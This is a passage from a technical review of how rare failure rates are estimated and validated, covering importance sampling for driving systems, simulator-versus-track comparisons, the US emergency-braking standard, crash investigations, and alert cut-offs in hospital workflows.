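| Naive, 50% detection | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
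| Naive, 50% detection | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

By the rule of three, the ordinary runs show only that the crash probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

### Thirty orders of magnitude apart

The naive and adaptive estimates differ by a factor of at least 10²⁹, even though both use the same formula for the same quantity and the formula is correct on average for both.

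The naive proposal, in which the detector works half the time, produces unrealistic crashes. In a realistic crash, the detector works almost throughout and fails only in the fraction of a second when the car should brake. The naive proposal hardly ever produces this pattern, since its chance of 90 detections in a row is about one in 10²⁷. Its crashes also contain dozens of harmless misses, each of which makes the run less likely in reality. A typical naive crash was 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than a typical adaptive one.

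So neither a high share of crashes nor a small standard error is evidence of a good estimate. With 100 runs, the naive estimate had a relative standard error of 18%, compared with 76% for the adaptive one, even though the naive estimate was far worse. The standard error is calculated only from the runs that happened, which didn't include the ones that mattered most.

The one warning sign was that the estimate grew by a factor of 18,000 when the number of naive runs rose from 100 to 1,000. If an estimate keeps climbing as runs are added, the runs have probably not yet included the important failures. Until they do, the estimate will usually be too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

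Nobody can check the adaptive estimate directly, because ordinary sampling would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash at that rate. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead rely on two indirect signs: the share of runs that crash and how likely those crashes are under the error model. They also repeated the search with two other safety scores and got 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That agreement gives some reassurance about the search, but all three versions used the same error model and a proposal that depended only on the distance between the cars, so they could have missed the same more likely route to a crash.

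### What the figure depends on

Even a perfect search would give the crash probability only for the error model, and the probability for the real detector may be very different. Given the 14 numbers, the error model draws each answer independently. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections from the road also affect detection. These factors are not among the 14 numbers and barely change during a five-second run, so they tend to make misses cluster.

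A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If each miss has a probability of 1.6%, regardless of earlier misses, the probability of eight in a row is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the first miss has a probability of 1.6% but each later one has a probability of 50%, because whatever hid the vehicle is still there, eight misses in a row happen about once in 8,000 runs. The 10,000 ordinary runs would then probably have included a crash.

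The estimate is also very sensitive to the error model's probabilities. If the true miss rate at close range were twice the modeled rate, the probability of eight independent misses would be 256 times higher. The ROC-AUC would not reveal the error, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, and doubling every miss probability does not change that order.

The model produces no false alarms, because it was trained on real obstacles one at a time. Leaving them out could make the crash estimate too high in this scenario, since a phantom obstacle would make the car brake early and might prevent the crash. But the test also leaves out the danger of a needless emergency stop at 70 km/h with traffic behind. A test like this could inform a limit on misses, but it can't help anyone choose a cut-off, because lowering the cut-off would appear to do no harm.

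It would therefore be a mistake to treat 5 in 10¹⁵ as a car's crash rate. The shape of the learned proposal is more useful because it shows at what distances misses are dangerous. The proposal left the detection rate at 98% to 99.9% while the cars were far apart and lowered it only as the gap closed.

### Sampling the traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) kept the driving system fixed and varied the traffic around it. They simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The car under test drove either mainly by lidar or with a neural network that also used rendered camera images. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded highway drivers controlled the other five. The proposal distribution could vary the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, and 404 parameters that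 govern how the other drivers behave.

A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%, which made dangerous runs 2 to 20 times more frequent.

These events were common enough to check against 1.3 million ordinary runs. The table gives dangerous runs per million for the lidar car, with standard errors.

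| Threshold | Ordinary, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Ordinary, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The importance-sampling estimates are all within a factor of two of the reference, but the method saves only a modest number of runs. At the two higher thresholds, it was hardly more precise than the same number of ordinary runs. Finding the proposal also took 500,000 runs on top of the 100,000 used for the estimates. If the team had used all 600,000 for ordinary sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 5 per million instead of 9.

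The search needed far fewer runs for the camera-based car, 20,000, and the standard errors at three of the four thresholds were less than half those of ordinary sampling. However, all four estimates were 33% to 56% lower than those from ordinary sampling. The four estimates come from the same runs, so chance could have lowered them all together, but missed failures would also lower them.

O'Kelly and colleagues stress that the probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate. Later work has focused more on that model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test that identifies the most critical nearby vehicle, makes its risky maneuvers more frequent and reweights the results. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts the frequency of simulated human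 errors until the crashes match real statistics. It assumes that the crash rate from each kind of error is proportional to how often the error occurs. This makes the response curve a straight line, but the runway calculation shows that such a curve can be far from straight when a failure takes several errors.

Some driving software fails so often that its failure rate can be observed directly. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 ordinary runs of the planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the result doesn't show how much detector error the system could tolerate.

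### Checks against a known failure rate

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested estimation methods on four simulated systems, using 10 million ordinary runs of each system to get a reference failure probability. They gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the test ten times. The table shows each method's average error relative to the reference, with the spread across repetitions.

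| System | Failures per million | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 59 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 22 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 66 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way and so found about half of the failures. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same estimate, which was 54% too low. The new method bases the push on which way the pendulum is already leaning, so it covers both sides. None of the four systems ran a trained detector, and their failure rates of 20 to 66 per million are far higher than 5 in 10¹⁵.

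Missing one kind of failure can lower the estimate by much more than half. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the resulting error can grow without limit while the measured error stays low. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable rises above 4 or falls below −3. The true failure probability is about one in 720. A proposal distribution centered on 4 almost never produces a value below −3, so it gives an estimate of one in 32,000, 44 times too low.

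Staged methods can also overestimate failure rates. Subset simulation multiplies the probabilities of successive stages, so five stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SCARCE* on a classifier of handwritten digits whose error rate they had measured by extensive ordinary sampling. The classical version systematically overestimated the failure rate. Replacing its hand-designed safety score with one learned from data cut the estimate's average error by a factor of 400 to 500. But they used the measured error rate to choose among candidate scores, which an engineer who doesn't know the failure rate can't do.

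The rarest events with a reliable reference come from language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often two small models would produce a particular word or word fragment, down to one time in a billion. They could calculate the reference precisely from the probabilities that the models assign to each next word. To make their estimates, they sampled from a proposal, which was a copy of the model with altered weights. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates on the smaller model fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. With the training of the proposal included, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

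A factor of 16 is good for such rare events, but it would be a wide margin in a safety budget. It also comes from a favorable case, where the researchers knew exactly what to steer the model toward. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostic, which checks how evenly the weights are spread, can give a good result even when whole groups of failures remain unseen.

### Finding failures without measuring them

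Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes between searching for any failure, searching for the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. These tasks are easy to confuse because all three can use similar software.

Warner and colleagues tested a truck's software by searching for perception errors that lead to collisions. In each test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and noise is added to that vehicle's perceived position. One search method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and another in 3.1%. These percentages are not failure rates, because both methods were designed to pick harmful noise and the paper doesn't reweight the runs to correct for this. The first method mostly found variations on a single pattern. Of the second method's nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the end, and planner errors caused the other five.

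The noise model itself resembles an acceptance threshold. Warner and colleagues based it on the largest position error that a specification might allow, which grows with distance, rather than on measurements of the truck's sensors. They argued that any sensor within this limit should be at least as safe. That is plausible if the errors are smaller and independent, but a sensor with small errors that all point the same way for several seconds could still be worse.

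### From an estimate to a bound

Someone who has to approve a system may prefer an upper limit on the failure probability to a best guess. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one by drawing a share α of the runs from the harsh proposal and the rest from ordinary conditions. No run can then have a weight above *W* = 1/(1 − α), which rules out the enormous weights that ruin other estimates. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

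*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*N* − 1))

where *Z* is the weighted estimate and *V* is the variance of the weighted results.

One test of the bound used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling. The true value, from 100 million runs, was about 0.0137.

The method tightens the bound when failures are common enough to find, but its guarantee requires many runs to rule out very rare ones. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound alone is at least 8.6/*N*, nearly three times the limit that the rule of three gives after an ordinary test with no failures. Even with a perfect proposal, supporting a limit of one in a million would take more than 8 million runs.

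Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, and perhaps some safe runs, and then estimate the probability of the whole region. If the classifier is poor, the estimate is too high instead of too low. But the guarantee that no failure lies outside the region depends on a geometric assumption about where failures occur, and that assumption may not hold for a complete car.

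These bounds apply to the simulated system. DNV, the assurance company that took part in the quadrotor work, writes in its account, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, that the simulator has to resemble the real system and the ordinary operating conditions have to be right. More runs can't test either requirement, because every run relies on the same simulator and the same assumed conditions.

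## Checking simulation against track tests and deployed vehicles

A response curve measured in a simulator applies to a real car only if the simulated car fails under the same conditions and about as often. Engineers can check this by repeating some of the tests with a physical vehicle, or by comparing the simulated failures with records from vehicles already on the road. Physical tests are slow and expensive, so engineers can run only a few. Field records cover far more driving, but they rarely contain the numbers needed to draw a curve.

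### A model car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale electric car with a simulated copy. The real car drove around an 11 m track at up to 5 km/h. The team rebuilt the track in the simulator from a high-resolution photograph and gave the simulated camera the same lens, height and frame rate as the real one. They trained three networks that steer from camera images, each once on real laps and once on simulated laps. All six models completed 50 laps without leaving the road.

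The team then distorted the camera images while the cars were driving. They used 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each. Testing three networks this way gave 285 combinations, and the team ran each for one lap in the simulator and one on the track. They gave each lap a severity score based on whether the car left the road, how early it did so, and whether it recovered.

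The score was the same in both settings for 165 combinations, or 58%. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. The overall failure counts look closer than that, since the simulated car left the road in 197 laps and the real car in 206. But the real car was less likely to recover, and the published counts show that this depended heavily on the type of distortion:

| Distortion | Laps in each setting | Simulated car left the track for good | Real car left the track for good |
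|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 65% | 68% |
| Blur | 75 | 48% | 76% |
| Weather effects | 60 | 83% | 82% |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 47% | 80% |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 13% | 18% |
| All | 285 | 53% | 67% |

Simulated tests with noise would have given about the right failure rate, but those with altered brightness would have greatly underestimated it. Stocco and colleagues suspect that the simulator leaves out details such as brief changes in lighting and the delay before the wheels respond to a steering command. The weather row doesn't show how well the simulator predicts failures in real fog and snow, because the tests on the real car also used image filters for both.

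The simulator overstated the effect of deliberate attacks, which push the network's steering to one side by adding a pattern to every image. Of 36 attacks, 16 had worse results in the simulator and none had worse results on the track. Since the simulator can either overstate or understate failure rates, multiplying them all by one factor would not correct them.

A successful lap in the simulator was also a poor reason to skip the track test, because the real car failed in 25 of the 86 combinations in which the simulated car succeeded. The networks' uncertainty in the simulator helped to identify these failures. Track-testing only the 42 combinations with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of them, but the four missed were all of the most serious kind.

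We can't assume the 58% agreement applies to full-size cars. With only one lap per setting, some of the mismatches may be due to chance. The real and simulated cars also ran separately trained networks, so part of the difference may come from the training rather than the simulator. The test used a toy car on an empty track, so it provides little evidence about driving in traffic.

The overall distribution of steering angles was statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, yet the cars took different paths. This matters for larger systems because a simulator can match a component's output on average and still get the system's behavior wrong.

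### Why a simulator need not look real

Many developers try to narrow this gap by making the simulated images more realistic. An alternative is to leave out the images and simulate only the component's errors. In a modular driving system, the planner never sees the road. It sees a list of objects, which Piazzoni and colleagues write as the true scene *W* plus an error *E*, so that the car's response is

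*R* = *DP*(*W* + *E*)

where *DP* is the driving policy, the software that decides what the car does. If *E* has the same distribution in the simulator as on the road, in every situation, the planner receives the same kinds of input in both. Given the same traffic and the same brakes, it will crash equally often, however crude the graphics. Innes and Ramamoorthy relied on this argument when they replaced a detector with an error model to estimate rare crashes.

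*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British company Five AI uses such error models to calibrate its simulations to real conditions. A detector may make different mistakes on rendered scenes than on the road, even if the images look realistic. Piazzoni and colleagues cite evidence that perception models transfer poorly between synthetic and real images.

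The argument is valid, but it depends on several conditions that are hard to meet. One is that the planner must get all its information from the object list. The argument therefore doesn't apply to end-to-end networks like those on the model car, which have no such list.

The simulator must also represent everything that affects the errors, including things the planner ignores. Piazzoni and colleagues give the color and material of an object as examples, since lidar works less well on dark surfaces. Clothing also matters. Two of the three SUVs that Kidd and Spivey tested at night did not slow for a mannequin wearing reflective strips. A simulator that represents a pedestrian only by position, size and speed cannot reproduce this. It could still match the average miss rate, but it would spread the misses over all pedestrians instead of concentrating them on the few with reflective strips.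 This can make a car look thousands of times safer than it is, as the pedestrian arithmetic showed.

Errors matter most in the last seconds before a collision, when a pedestrian is very close and hard braking tips the camera toward the road. Ordinary recordings contain few such moments, so an error model fitted to those recordings has to extrapolate to cover them.

Finally, the simulated tires, brakes and other road users must behave like real ones. Otherwise, a difference between simulated and real driving could come from the vehicle's motion rather than the error model. The physical tests that Piazzoni and colleagues call for therefore have to check both the motion and the error model.

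Hawasly and colleagues consider extensive physical testing practically impossible, because there are too many combinations of conditions and the most important events are rare. But track tests don't have to reproduce the whole response curve. Engineers can use the simulation to predict the results of a few tests, including how far from the obstacle the car will stop, and then run them. If the real car keeps stopping two meters closer than predicted, that reveals a problem long before anyone could measure a difference in collision rates.

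### The US standard for automatic emergency braking

Regulators also use track tests to decide whether a car is good enough to sell. The main US example is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, or FMVSS 127, which covers cars and light trucks. The full text is in the online edition of the federal regulations, as eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It applies to the complete vehicle on a test track:

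| Test | Speed of the tested car | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 10–100 km/h | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead driving at 20 km/h | 40–100 km/h | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead braking | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian standing in the path | 10–55 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian walking along the path | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
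| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap between two parked vehicles | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

In some of the tests with vehicles ahead, including all those above 80 km/h, a machine also presses the brake pedal to imitate a driver who reacts but doesn't brake hard enough. One pedestrian test, run at up to 50 km/h, uses a child mannequin that emerges from behind parked vehicles. The last two tests check for false braking. The limit of 0.25 g is about 2.5 m/s², so a car may brake slightly for a steel plate and still pass.

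The standard sets no error rate for the detector, which makes sense because detectors with very different error rates can get the same test result. At 80 km/h, the test begins five seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it has to start about 31 m away, or 1.4 seconds before impact. A detector that processes ten images a second gets about 36 chances to detect the vehicle before then. It could miss half of them and the car might still stop in time, while a detector with far fewer misses could fail if they all came just before the car had to brake. Each manufacturer has to work out the acceptable error rate for its own design.

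Because the tester can choose any speed within most of these ranges, manufacturers can't tune a car to pass at one particular speed. The other conditions are much narrower, so a pass is evidence only about driving on a dry road with clean sensors, no rain or fog, and no low sun ahead.

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. An amendment that November, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test but left most requirements unchanged. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, which covers the dispute up to spring 2026.

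The regulations require most manufacturers to comply from September 1, 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this date to September 1, 2031, and the date for small manufacturers to a year after that. The proposal would also clarify how far a test speed may deviate from its target and add a procedure for checking that the car detects its own malfunctions. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, so the extension is not yet final.

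### What a few clean runs can show

The standard doesn't specify how many times to run each test. According to NHTSA's notice of the final rule, the Alliance objected that the agency's research for the standard had included only one test per vehicle at each speed range in each scenario. One run without a collision is weak evidence, because a car that hits the mannequin one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time.

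| Runs without a collision | Highest failure probability still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The standard lists 24 combinations of scenario, lighting and manual braking. If a car passes one run of each, an engineer can be 95% confident only that its average failure probability across the 24 is below about 12%, a bound far above the failure rates that matter on public roads.

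Small numbers of runs are a problem for manufacturers too. A car with a 1% chance of failing each test has a 21% chance of failing at least one of the 24. NHTSA asked for comments on letting a car use several runs to meet the requirement. An unlucky failure would then matter less, but bad cars would also be more likely to pass.

A few runs can reveal large, repeatable faults. If a car never brakes for a certain kind of pedestrian, one run with that pedestrian will show it. A small number of track tests could therefore expose the problem with reflective clothing, while a much larger number of simulated runs would miss it if the simulator did not model clothing.

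The comments in NHTSA's notice also show how a test for misses can create pressure to accept more false alarms. Honda argued that avoiding all contact at higher speeds would force current systems to brake when recognition was much less certain. Manufacturers would, in effect, lower the confidence cut-off for braking to gain time. Bosch, a parts supplier, reported that above about 75 km/h its systems had trouble combining sensor data reproducibly in time to stop. But Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, said that existing technology could meet the requirement, and IIHS had seen some cars avoid every collision at 70 km/h, the highest speed it tested.

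The standard includes only two false-braking scenarios, so it could miss much of the harm from a lower cut-off. A car might pass both and still brake for shadows, signs or bridges.

### Uber: a delay meant to prevent false alarms

A fatal accident in 2018 shows the opposite danger, that of suppressing false alarms too strongly. On the evening of March 18, an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to its summary, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was traveling at 45 mph (72 km/h).

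Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reports that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 113 m away. Gentle braking from there, at less than 2 m/s², would have stopped the car in time. But the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other".

These label changes did so much harm because the tracking software treated her as a new object each time and discarded her earlier path, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains. When the label was "unknown", the software treated her as stationary, so it could not predict that she was about to enter the car's lane. Piazzoni and colleagues later produced the same kind of failure in simulation.

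The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a function called "action suppression" then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added the function to prevent unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The car was traveling at 72 km/h, so it was 24 m from the pedestrian when the system detected the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 8 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 km/h. The same braking a second later would have reduced it only to about 66 km/h. Real brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the actual benefit of braking immediately would have been somewhat smaller.

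Two other safeguards failed to prevent the crash. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. A human operator in the driver's seat did not stop the car in time.

The delay would have looked like an improvement if Uber's engineers had judged it only by how many needless hard stops it prevented. Its drawback appears only in tests that include both real emergencies and a component that recognizes them late.

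### Waymo: a pole with a low damage score

Waymo's June 2024 recall followed a much less serious crash. On May 21, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix was pulling over in an alley to pick up a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 672 cars to update their software.

Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the perception system had assigned the pole a low "damage score". The map also showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley. The perception system had thus misjudged an object in plain view. The planner apparently relied on that judgment, or on an edge in the map, to keep the car away from the pole. Waymo's remedy changed both the map and the scoring of poles.

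A standard detection test could have counted Waymo's pole and Uber's pedestrian as successes, since the systems had detected both. Engineers who inject only missed objects and phantom objects would not reproduce either crash. They would also have to inject wrong labels, lost tracks and wrong damage scores, and they can use the crash records to help choose which of these to try.

### Freightliner: trucks that stop for nothing

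False braking is harder to trace to a component error. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after the 18 complaints of automatic braking on a clear road. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line. Some trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, but it is unclear which error caused the braking. The system could have detected an object that wasn't there, or wrongly placed a real object, such as a guardrail, in the truck's path. An engineer would fix the detector in the first case and the path calculation in the second.

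When regulators asked for comments on emergency braking in heavy trucks, drivers reported false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on curves. The FMVSS 127 tests for lighter vehicles include neither situation. The test car drives straight, does not pass under bridges, and has no other objects within 7.4 m on either side of its path unless the test calls for them. A car could therefore pass the tests without any false braking and still have the faults that truck drivers described.

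The danger of a phantom depends on the braking rule. A brief error slows the vehicle only a little if it brakes just while the phantom persists, but the same error leaves a truck stationary in traffic if braking, once started, continues to a standstill. Nobody can calculate a tolerable false-alarm rate from the complaints without knowing which rule the trucks followed.

### What field records leave out

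Accident records usually omit the errors from which a vehicle recovered. Before the fatal crash, the Uber system may have changed its classification of thousands of pedestrians without hitting them, because the car stopped or they walked clear. Suppose ten crashes happened after a vehicle lost track of someone. If vehicles lost track of someone 1,000 times, one loss in 100 led to a crash. If they did so a million times, one in 100,000 did. The crash reports would be identical, but the tolerable rate of lost tracks would differ by a factor of 1,000.

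Engineers could count the recoveries if the vehicles logged every encounter and someone identified the errors in the logs. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian but drives safely past, nothing prompts it to flag the encounter as unusual.

Records often also omit exposure, meaning how far the vehicles drove and what they encountered. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's cars had 37 crashes in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and that the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven. The low share of crashes in which the Uber car was the striking vehicle doesn't clearly show that it drove safely, because a car that brakes needlessly can cause others to hit it, as the competition car showed.

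Eighteen complaints about Freightliner trucks are even harder to interpret. They might represent almost all the false stops or a tiny fraction, since many drivers never file a complaint. News coverage can also increase the number of complaints, even if the trucks brake no more often than before.

Software updates make it hard to collect enough data on any one version. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million miles takes three million miles without one. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles a month needs six months to cover that distance. If its software changes every month, no version accumulates enough miles. Engineers can pool miles from different versions only if they have reason to think that the updates didn't make this failure more likely, and even a small change to a tracker or a braking delay can make it more likely.

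Field records can still show that a simulator is wrong. If a simulation predicts one crash of a certain type per billion miles and two occur in the first million miles on the road, the error model or the simulated traffic is almost certainly wrong. Engineers can then recreate the crashes in the simulator, find which error or condition was missing, and remeasure the response curve with it included.

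## Thresholds in clinical workflows

In a hospital, the effect of a model's output usually depends on what a person does next. For example, a model might estimate each patient's risk of a dangerous infection, and software might raise an alert when the risk is above a cut-off. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to act. The system includes the staff's response, so a patient can go undiagnosed because the model gave a low score, because nobody read the alert, or because the patient went home before anyone followed it up.

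### The cost-ratio rule

There is a textbook rule for setting the cut-off when the model outputs a probability. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and no alert has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be measured in dollars, years of life or any other unit.

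The rule requires a calibrated score, which means about 10% of the patients with a score of 10% have the disease. If only 5% of them do, the rule produces alerts that do more harm than good. ROC-AUC doesn't detect this problem because it measures only how well the score ranks patients.

Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, estimate the cost of errors by a model that predicts whether a patient newly admitted to Stanford Hospital will die within a year. A high score prompts staff to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the care the patient would want. Using data from an earlier trial, they estimate that care for a suitable patient costs $37,085 in the six months after discharge without the conversation and $28,613 with it, so a miss costs $8,472. A needless conversation costs $3,324. The rule then gives a cut-off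 of 3,324 / (3,324 + 8,472), or 28%.

Even so, applying the 28% directly to this model's score would be risky. The score estimates the risk of death, but the benefit depends on whether the conversation is appropriate, which a palliative care nurse judged from patients' charts. A score can be calibrated for one and not the other. Jung and colleagues avoided the problem by trying every cut-off and keeping the one with the best result.

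### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a set of alerts does after subtracting the harm from false alarms. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a model for postpartum depression, gives the standard formula:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *P* / (1 − *P*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *P* is the cut-off. If *P* comes from the cost-ratio rule, *P* / (1 − *P*) equals C_FP / C_FN, so the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of misses.

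Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Each false alarm then counts as a ninth of a missed case.

| Policy | Septic patients found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alert for everybody | 50 | 950 | −56 |
| Alert above a 10% risk | 40 | 160 | 22 |

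The model's alerts are worth as much as finding 22 septic patients with no false alarms. Alerting for every patient finds all 50 septic patients but does more harm than good.

*Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* makes the same comparison for a complication of aneurysm repair. At a 20% cut-off, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, finds that few studies report net benefit, and that a large study that reported it found only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

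### When staff can't answer every alert

Net benefit counts every correct alert as a patient helped. In the example, the model raises 200 alerts. If staff have time for only 50 and choose them at random, they reach 10 septic patients and 40 others, and the net benefit falls from 22 to about 6.

Suppose the hospital raises the cut-off until only 50 patients are above it, and 20 of those have sepsis. The net benefit is 20 − 30/9, or about 17. This cut-off is too high according to the rule, but its net benefit is three times that of the cut-off the rule gives. The rule applies to each patient separately, but when time is short, visiting one patient means not visiting another.

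Some developers choose a threshold based on the workload its alerts would create. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, considers only thresholds that would raise alerts for 5% to 20% of patients. At 10%, its models would have produced about six alerts a day. In *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, the developers chose a threshold for emergency departments that kept false alarms low but missed more patients, because few staff were available to review alerts. They relied on separate rules, such as whether the patient had received an overdose antidote on the way to the hospital, to catch patients the model missed.

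Staff may ignore alerts even when they have time for them. If they ignore a fixed share at random, and an ignored alert has the same effect as no alert, the net benefit falls by that share but the best cut-off stays the same. The best cut-off changes if frequent false alarms make staff ignore more alerts. If staff act on 30% of the 200 alerts produced by the lower cut-off and 70% of the 50 produced by the higher one, the net benefit is about 7 at the lower cut-off and about 12 at the higher one.

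Those response rates are invented, but real ones vary widely. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* found that staff at an English hospital overrode 69% of alerts, and cites earlier studies with rates from 49% to 96%. Overriding an alert can be the right decision if the alert is false, but timing also affected how staff responded. Doctors were less likely to act on reminders to assess blood clot risk when the reminders appeared during ward rounds, because they usually did those assessments in the afternoon. Showing the reminder in the afternoon might therefore help more patients than improving the model behind it.

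### Simulating the workflow

In 2023, Wornow, Ross, Callahan and Shah published APLUS ML, software that estimates how much a model is worth within a particular workflow. It moves simulated patients through a clinic one day at a time. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the software to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, using real risk scores from three models for 4,452 patients.

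About 35 patients visit the simulated clinic each day. In one workflow, a team of nurses reviews the day's scores and decides whom to follow up. They can choose the patients with the highest scores or a random selection of those above the cut-off. In the other workflow, each patient's doctor gets an alert and may ignore it. Doctors who act on it order a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. They treat mild cases and refer the rest to a specialist.

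In the tutorial's example settings for the second workflow, many correctly flagged patients never reach the specialist they need, for reasons a more accurate model can't fix. Doctors read 80% of alerts and order the test for 95% of those patients, and 80% of referrals go ahead. Together, these rates mean that at most 61% of correctly flagged patients who need a specialist can join the waiting list. If doctors read only 4% of alerts, at most 3% can. The specialist sees two patients a day on three days a week, and patients who can't get an appointment within 30 days go untreated.

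The workflow also changes the losses used to set the cut-off. The tutorial values a year of healthy life at 1, a healthy year on needless medication at 0.95, a year with treated disease at 0.90, and a year with untreated moderate disease at 0.85. A miss and a needless prescription therefore each lose 0.05. Because these losses are equal, the cost-ratio rule would put the cut-off at 50% if every alert led straight to medication.

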